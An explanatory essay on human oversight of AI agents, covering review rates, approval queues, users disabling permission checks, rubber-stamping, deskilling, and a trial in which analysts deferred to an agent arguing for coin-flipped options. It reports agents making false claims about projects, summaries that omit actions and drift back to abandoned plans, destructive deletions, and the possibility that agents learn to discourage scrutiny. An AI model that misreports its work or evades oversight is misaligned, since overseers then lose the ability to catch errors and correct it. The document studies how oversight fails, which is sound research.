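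The model is too favourable to review because it assumes that a reviewer catches everything. With a 15% catch rate and no spreading, reviewing an action is worthwhile only if its expected harm is more than about 6.7 times the cost of the review. The book's numbers are illustrative, and it says nobody has estimated them for real agents. It also concludes an organisation needs a separate review rate for each kind of action, since the law may require a person for some decisions and there may not be enough reviewers for the rest.

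### When should a person take back control?

A fixed review rate doesn't change with how a run is going. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who can take over from an agent after things start to go wrong and hand control back later. In the model, each incident makes further incidents more likely for a while.

Incidents are either false claims about the project or actions that don't fit what the agent can do. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script in the wrong place after its search had found the script's location. Later, it reported that a set-up step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step.

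In the model, the rate of incidents at any moment is:

background rate + (1 − checking effort) × lingering effect of past incidents

Each incident adds to the lingering effect, which then fades. While a person is in charge, they choose how much effort to put into checking. Full effort removes the lingering effect but leaves the background rate unchanged.

The model makes several other assumptions:

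- The supervisor sees each incident when it happens.
- Checking makes incidents less frequent but no less severe.
- A person costs more to run the project than the agent does, and every change of control carries a fee.
- The supervisor chooses how urgently to switch, and the change then comes after a random delay.

The decision rule compares the expected value of the rest of the project under each controller, after subtracting costs and a penalty for risk. The supervisor switches only if the gain from switching is greater than the fee, which is 0.20 in the paper's units. Above that, the switching rate rises with the gain as (gain − 0.20)/0.30, up to a maximum of 4 per unit of time.

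A project in the simulation lasts eight units of time. If each unit were an hour, even the most urgent takeover would take 15 minutes on average, whereas the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Yan and colleagues leave emergency stops out of the model and describe permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence.

Calculating the exact values requires information that a real supervisor wouldn't have, such as the true incident rate. The researchers therefore trained a program to decide from the record of incidents and the state of the project. In simulations, it did better than leaving either the agent or a person in charge throughout.

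The best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly one incident led to another. When the agent started in charge, the person was in control 46.4% of the time at the baseline strength, 0.9% at half that strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. The fixed cost of human control mattered about as much. As it rose from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it, the person's share of the time fell from 76.0% to 13.7%. The right amount of supervision could therefore range from almost none to constant, depending on the agent.

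There is some evidence from real agents that incidents cluster. Past incidents improved predictions of later ones in two collections of recorded runs, one of coding sessions and one of tasks with conflicting goals. The coding test was small, with 52 incidents in 78 sessions, and some of its clustering may reflect harder jobs. The conflicting-goals test accounted for the AI model and the scenario, which makes that explanation less likely. Neither test examined whether a person taking over would reduce incidents, so that part of the model remains an assumption.

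The most doubtful assumption is that the supervisor sees every incident. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, nothing flagged a deviation, so a supervisor waiting for visible warnings would have had nothing to respond to. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that slow detection could let incidents accumulate, which might make continuous supervision more valuable than their results suggest.

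### The cost of waiting

Suppose one person can review 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes. If 10 requests arrive each hour, the reviewer is busy half the time, and each request takes six minutes on average from arrival to decision. At 19 an hour, it takes an hour. The formula is:

average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. The time includes the three-minute review itself. The formula describes the simplest standard queue, with one reviewer who takes requests in order. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times vary randomly around their average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and nobody withdraws a request. If 20 or more arrive each hour, the queue never settles down and the average wait keeps growing.

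The reviewer facing 19 requests an hour has a strong incentive to hurry. Spending 90 seconds on each request instead of three minutes would cut the average turnaround from an hour to less than three minutes, but a hurried reviewer will probably miss more. Removing half of the requests would cut the turnaround to less than six minutes and still leave three minutes to review each remaining request. If the removed requests are the least dangerous, the office gets almost all of the speed and loses little protection.

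Adding reviewers in series lengthens the delay. If the first reviewer approves nearly everything, a second reviewer working at the same speed adds almost another hour.

In practice, an agent waiting for approval often can't make another request, so the queue stops growing once every agent is in it. The agents then spend most of their time idle. Suppose one reviewer handles 20 requests an hour from 25 agents that each work for 15 minutes between requests. The reviewer gets to each agent once every 75 minutes, so each agent spends 60 of those minutes waiting.

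An agent in this example waits 80% of the time. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the same figure for Anthropic, where waiting for a person took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Permission requests probably explain little of that, because Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default. The agents were presumably waiting mostly for answers, decisions or new instructions. Removing approval prompts can therefore speed up a single task without removing the main bottleneck.

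### Ways round the prompts

When approvals slow people down, many switch some of them off. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) to run without approval. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is much the same because a Python program can also delete files or send data. It isn't clear whether those percentages refer to all users or only to users with rules, so the share of all users who had largely removed the checkpoint could be between a quarter and a half.

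In addition, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. If a checkpoint catches 70% of bad actions when it is on, but is off in a quarter of sessions, and those sessions are as risky as the rest, it catches about 53% of bad actions overall. The sessions may not be equally risky, since some people probably turn off the checks because the agent is working in a sealed container where it can do little damage, while others may do it because they are in a hurry.

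A company that asks for approval before every action could therefore end up less protected than one that asks only before the most dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of permission prompts that they were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely.

Removing prompts may also increase output. Among Anthropic's business customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But they chose to use it, and people who produce more code may be more likely to do so. Pull requests also measure the amount of code rather than its value. Somebody usually has to review each one, so some of the time saved on approvals may go to that later review.

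### More output than anyone can read

Reviewing finished work avoids the constant interruptions, but there may be too much work to review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, agents' interactive working hours at the company were six times employees' hours. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

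Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains how the researchers reached that figure. They converted each department's average output into words, at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The results vary enormously:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output per person |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
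| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent an entire 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

These figures could be too high or too low. Much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, such as notes on a search that found nothing. But 250 words a minute is too fast to judge whether a contract or a piece of code is right. Anthropic also uses agents far more heavily than most companies, so its staff face an unusually large amount of output.

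People therefore have to choose what to look at, and agents currently give them little help. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compares the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. A reviewer who takes such requests in order may spend hours on trivial ones before reaching one that matters. Some staff have tried using another agent to sort the requests by urgency. That can shorten the queue, but the sorting agent also has a catch rate, and a dangerous request that it marks as trivial may never reach a person.

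## Do people read what they approve?

The right person can receive a request on time and still approve it without reading it. A manager who approves the chair order two seconds after it appears may be tired, may be deferring to the agent, or may have good reason to expect that the order is fine, and an observer couldn't tell which from the click alone.

Approval fatigue is only one cause of rubber-stamping. A tired reviewer may skim a request they would have read properly when fresh. Automation bias can affect even a fresh reviewer who reads everything. For example, a manager might see on the supplier's page that the chairs are non-returnable but believe the approval screen instead.

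Whether trust in an agent is justified depends on its record and on how much harm an error would do. The manager is right to let the agent read web pages unchecked, but it would be a mistake to leave payments unchecked too. People whose trust is justified check more carefully when more is at stake, whereas tired people may miss a large payment as easily as a small one.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A tool that treats their repeated approvals as growing trust, and so asks for approval less often, may be responding to fatigue. The most direct way to distinguish fatigue from trust is to show reviewers a request they ought to reject and count how many reject it.

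### One dangerous command

Anthropic published such a trial in August 2026, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

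Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Comparing the two case by case gives:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester's approval to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). Some dangerous commands were probably harder for both people and the check to detect.

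Testers also did worse later in sessions, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the early and late testers, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so careless reviewers may make up more of the late group. Anthropic doesn't explain how the timing of the command was chosen.

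People might do better in their own work, where a bad command could destroy something they care about. Research on browser warnings suggests that artificial settings affect how people respond. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2007 laboratory study in which 53% of participants clicked past a security warning on a bank's website. Among those logging in with their own details, 36% did. In a later study, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

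The testers in Anthropic's trial were probably more careful than usual for other reasons too. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas the PocketOS deletion looked like routine cleanup.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The dangerous commands were presumably the kind it had built the check to block. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would catch only 41%.

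The larger omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check or the testers rejected. That figure matters because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The nearest evidence comes from Gusto, the payroll company, where the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so the check rejected safe commands in at most that share of sessions.

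Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if people review those changes far more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but the rate alone can't show that, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve.

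Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. An attentive reviewer rejects 90% of the dangerous requests and about 2% of the safe ones. A careless reviewer rejects 3% of requests at random. Both approve about 97% of requests, but the careless reviewer catches only 3% of the dangerous ones.

The much higher rejection rate for plans, 39%, doesn't settle whether people read what they approve either. A permission request usually offers less to disagree with than a plan does, so the two rates would differ somewhat even if people read both equally carefully. The trial is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew that all of those 1,053 commands should have been rejected.

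### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe any harm was. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

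Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users in this comparison chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one, so those who had adopted auto mode by June may have been more experienced or doing safer work. "Manual approval" also doesn't mean a person approved each harmful action, since about half of users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Part of the 6.3% may come from those rules and not from careless clicking.

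The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six would involve serious harm under manual approval (6.3% of 100) and about seven in auto mode (2.4% of 300), making auto mode slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the comparison supports the trial only weakly.

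### When experienced users step in

People can supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting, without approving each action. In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

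Some of the increase follows from how the product works. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by rejecting a request. Once they turn approvals off, they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if users objected no more often than before. People who found the agent frustrating may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the experienced group differ from new users in more than experience.

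Users' reasons for interrupting Claude have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Others already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). Some of the corrections may have stopped dangerous actions, but the study didn't count those separately. Interruptions show that users are paying attention to whether the work is going well, but that may not be enough to notice a harmful command when the rest is fine.

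Supervision also appears to decrease as tasks get harder. Among agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly makes up for reduced supervision by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, although nobody has shown that it stops at the right moments.

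### Why people miss rare errors

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people are much more likely to miss targets in a visual search when those targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

The effect can be large. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when the images came in a set where cancer was much more common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a luggage-screening game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those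 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Missing more of the rare errors is partly rational. Suppose the manager notices something slightly odd about an order. Let L be how many times likelier that oddity is in a bad order than in a good one. If rejecting a bad order prevents all of its damage, the manager should reject when:

L > ((1 − b) × F) / (b × D)

As before, b is the share of orders that are bad, D is the damage from a bad order, and F is the cost of a false stop. If D is £2,840, F is £40 and b is 5%, the threshold is about 0.27, so the manager should reject an order unless the evidence clearly favours it. If b is 0.1%, the threshold is about 14. The manager should then ignore small oddities, and will correctly approve some bad orders that it would be right to reject if bad orders were common.

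Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. A T was present in half the searches for some people and in 10% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses of the 60 people whose results the researchers kept, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity.

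So the problem is hard to fix by telling people to take more care. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had got them right, but it also increased false alarms.

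Unlike a target in a crowded image, a dangerous command in a permission prompt is in plain view, so the reviewer has to understand it rather than find it. The rational threshold and mind-wandering should still affect anyone who sees hundreds of safe requests for each dangerous one.

People did much better in a smaller experiment, perhaps partly because the actions they needed to catch were less rare. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

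People asked to approve each action stopped roughly 60% of the unrequested ones, while automated review stopped about 54% and the rules stopped 40%. Unrequested actions made up 39% of the total, so people had good reason to expect them. There were also too few prompts to cause much fatigue, and each described its action in ordinary language.

The rules failed mainly because people set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask me" instead of deciding in advance. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. The group saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet approved a larger share of the unrequested actions than the group that saw every prompt. Showing people fewer prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that they will judge the remaining ones better.

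### What 25 million browser warnings show

Browser makers had to deal with repeated security prompts long before AI agents existed. Akhawe and Felt recorded what people did with more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in the spring and summer of 2013. Because the data came from ordinary browsing, it avoids the artificial setting of a laboratory. The share of warnings that people clicked through varied widely:

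| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings about harmful software and fake sites, and those warnings were nearly always correct. They ignored far more of the warnings about a site's identity, which often appear because a harmless site is misconfigured. Some of that was justified, because people had learned which warnings were often wrong.

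Users also showed signs of fatigue. The most common identity error in Chrome accounted for 56% of its identity warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. They clicked through warnings about expired security certificates, which were less common, 57% of the time. They also dismissed the common error faster. About half of its click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Frequency may not be the only cause, because a site with the common error may show it on every visit, and regular visitors may know that the site is safe.

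Chrome users' higher rate of clicking through identity warnings may have a similar explanation. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Extra clicks seemed to deter few people. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about harmful software and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users went ahead more often.

*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports that by 2018, better-designed warnings had raised the share of people who heeded them, although many people probably still didn't understand them.

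A browser warning appears only when something looks wrong, but an agent's permission prompt can appear for any command, so most permission prompts are false alarms by design. The browser results suggest that people would pay more attention if prompts appeared mainly for actions likely to be harmful. One way to reduce needless prompts is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed area where it can do little damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

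### Reading without understanding

People who read a prompt may still not learn what they are approving. In Chrome, users clicked the link explaining an identity warning only 1.6% of the time, so they nearly always decided from the main screen alone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in commercial agent products show a single line of code, which gives the reviewer less information than a plan or a marked-up list of changes to a file.

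*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). In one prompt, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a common way to install software. Approving it lets the agent run any code in that file, but the prompt doesn't show the code.

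Even a full description of an action would sometimes not be enough to judge it, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed may lie outside the action. For example, the purchasing agent's request to email a file to a supplier may look harmless even if an earlier step copied the company's card details into that file. The manager would have to remember or look up the earlier step to see the danger.

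Inattentive reviewers and unclear requests therefore need separate remedies. Even a rested reviewer can't judge a command whose effects are hidden, and describing those effects clearly helps only if the reviewer is still reading.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

So far, the reviewer has been someone who could judge the work but might not be paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers may also lose the ability to judge it. They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared at the moment when the machine most needs help. Applied to agents, the argument runs:

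1. Overseeing an agent takes skill at the task and a good grasp of what the agent is currently doing.
2. People maintain both by doing the work themselves.
3. People who use agents do less of the work.
4. The longer they use agents, therefore, the worse they become at overseeing them.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents will learn to produce work that discourages scrutiny. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as a possibility and presents no new data.

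The claim about understanding what the agent is doing is reasonably well supported, and it could hold even without a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Even a skilled reviewer who didn't write the code has to work out how it functions before they can find a fault in it.

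There is less evidence that skills decay. In the best-known study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling only in this study.

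The drop might not be a loss of skill. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections, including that neither the number of growths found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. It's also hard to see why experts would lose a fifth of their detection rate within three months.

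Randomised experiments give clearer results over shorter periods. *Brainrot* (2026) describes one in which Shen and Tamkin gave some of 52 novice software engineers access to AI while they learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with access understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. A reviewer of an agent's code has to do both. But these engineers failed to gain a skill, which is different from losing one they already had.

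*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but how often they had asked mattered less than how much they had kept reasoning on their own. People who struggle with puzzles may also ask for more help, which could explain part of the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment that found no loss of skill after AI assistance, and cautions that short experiments don't establish a lasting decline.

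The argument is about how well people catch an agent's mistakes after months of supervising it. None of these studies measured that, because they all tested how well people do a task without AI. The concern is strongest for people who start using agents before they have learned the work, because they may never acquire the skill to review it. It is also reasonable to worry that experts will suffer a lasting loss of skill, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

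One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose could also provide the missing evidence. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's work and record whether reviewers catch them, as airports do by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. If reviewers caught fewer planted errors after 750 sessions than they had as beginners, that would support the claim that oversight erodes itself, while catching more would support Anthropic's view that experience sharpens judgement. Planting errors and giving quick feedback might also improve detection, as the bursts of frequent targets did in visual search, although reviewers would probably reject more good work too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

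## Do experts and second reviewers judge independently?

Before the search agent recommends model K to the manager, it narrows thirty chairs to three, chooses which facts to show about each, and writes a case for K. The manager can check that case carefully and still not see what the agent left out.

Agents' accounts of their own work can leave out a great deal. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026) describes Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich's study of 5,851 coding sessions, in which agents' final summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of the missing actions were presumably routine and didn't need to be listed. But the summaries also drifted back towards the original plan, most strongly when the agent had abandoned it, which is when a reviewer most needs to know what changed. One of the study's validation checks failed,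 so the researchers call the summaries thin rather than false.

### Opinions set by coin flip

In ordinary work, it is hard to tell whether an expert who agrees with an agent has deferred to it, since both may simply be right. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study published in October, solved this problem by choosing at random what the agent would argue for. The 50 participants, all practitioners of causal inference (the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect), each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code.

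The data described a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise to end it. To estimate the effect, each analyst had to make four decisions:

- **Measure:** crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs.
- **Method:** comparing how farms' results changed over time, or comparing their levels after statistical adjustment.
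- **Coverage:** only the farms that had enrolled, or the whole membership.
- **Weighting:** counting every farm equally, or giving more weight to those that produced more.

Both options were defensible each time. But according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese article on the trial, each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

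A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view and make the best honest case for it. It could not falsify data, and it had to concede if the evidence clearly favoured the other option. The analysts weren't told about the coin flips, and none guessed.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 81% on coverage to 92% on the measure of productivity.

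The study's main estimate is that analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, 72% of the choices would have gone whichever way the coin landed. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and would have matched the coin half the time by luck. Adding those 14 points to the 72 gives the 86%.

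The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it opposed expansion. The registered estimate of the effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. The researchers suggest that analysts had little left to decide by then, because they could simply compare their estimate with the threshold.

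The earlier choices had largely produced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If this result holds up, a checkpoint at the final recommendation would come too late, because the reviewer would be approving a conclusion that followed from choices nobody had reviewed.

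### What the analysts' explanations left out

Afterwards, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had not (71 and 73 points out of 100).

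They weren't necessarily hiding the agent's role, nor had they necessarily forgotten it. They were asked for their reasons, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally give that argument. But anyone reading their answers would have had little chance of telling which choices the agent had settled. So a company that asks reviewers to justify each approval in writing can't treat a good justification as proof of independent judgement.

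### Deference without error

Both options were defensible, so the trial measured how often analysts deferred to the agent, not how often they accepted its mistakes. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight the farms had no obvious reason to reject the agent's suggestion. The 86% figure therefore can't be compared with the 86% of dangerous commands that testers approved in Anthropic's earlier trial, and the match between the two is a coincidence.

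Working with the agent may have prevented mistakes. Six of the 11 analysts who did the task without AI made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 had chosen to work without it, so they may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. The agent could plausibly have both improved the analysts' code and decided the judgement calls for them.

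Expertise may help more with errors than with matters of judgement. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) followed 20 professionals as they used an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and examine the agent's work. In the coin-flip trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Experts can check work for mistakes, but that doesn't help them choose between two sound options. However, the trial had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

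People don't always defer to AI. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that read medical images better than two-thirds of radiologists. Seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, partly because they had trouble knowing when to trust the tool and often overrode its confident predictions. The results may differ from the coin-flip trial partly because this tool only gave predictions, while the agent in that trial argued its case and did the work.

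The trial has other limits. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The agent was also instructed to argue for one side. An ordinary agent might present the alternatives more fairly, but it would still favour some options. When not instructed to favour an option, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

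The coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, but an ordinary agent would push nearly all of them the same way. If two analysts each followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on about 76% of decisions (0.86² + 0.14²), even if neither option was better and they never spoke. The second analyst's agreement would look like confirmation, though much of it would come from the agent they shared.

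### Two people in the cockpit

Psychologists studied the same problem in aviation long before AI agents existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but their gauges and other instruments were always right.

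On six occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. On six others, the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those events, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the rest.

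If one person follows a wrong recommendation 65% of the time, as these students did, two people judging independently would both follow it only about 43% of the time. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong recommendations, and just as likely to miss events that the automation had failed to report. The study could have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of the large one that independent judgment would produce.

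Training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but not the number of unreported events they missed. In the chair purchase, training might make the manager more sceptical when the agent recommends a bad order, but it probably wouldn't help the manager notice that the approval screen omits the return terms.

### Double-checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a child's medicine before one of them gives it. Westbrook, Li, Raban and 15 co-authors tested this practice by watching 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021).

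Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did the check, but only 36 of those doses (1%) received an independent one. In more than nine cases out of ten, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the result. For example, the first nurse might read out the dose she had calculated and ask a colleague to confirm it.

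Primed checks did not detectably reduce errors or their potential severity compared with a check by one nurse. They took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per thousand doses. The study was observational, so nurses may have skipped the second check when a dose was simple, which would make double-checking look less useful than it is. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

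Other research doesn't settle the question. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 eligible studies, ten of them observational. Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* reported advice that pharmacists should keep following recommendations for independent checks until there is better evidence. That seems sensible, since the study found problems with checks that were called independent but weren't.

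### How an extra safeguard can backfire

The evidence from the crews and the nurses suggests that a second person may add nothing. The political scientist Scott Sagan went further, arguing that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards might backfire: common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation.

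A common-mode error is a single fault that makes several safeguards fail together. Sagan worried that adding a safeguard can create such a fault. For instance, every new guard is another person who might help an attacker from the inside. Similarly, an extra approver can give an attacker another account to steal, if that account can also change the order.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into those where one failure causes another and those with a common outside cause. Reviewers can fail in either way. If a second nurse accepts a wrong dose because the first nurse read it out, the first mistake has caused the second. If two managers miss the terms of return because the screen omits them, their mistakes have a common cause, even if they never spoke to each other.

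Social shirking means people make less effort when they believe others will do the job. If a manager working alone catches 70% of bad orders, two reviewers who each catch more than about 45% still do better if their errors are independent, because two reviewers at that rate together catch about 70%. For n reviewers, the threshold is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), where c is the catch rate of one person working alone. If the reviewers' errors are correlated, the threshold is higher.

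*Redundancy and Reliability* uses an economic model to show that this kind of shirking can make a system with more people less reliable, though it doesn't always. In the sepsis experiment, AI agents in teams also left problems to one another.

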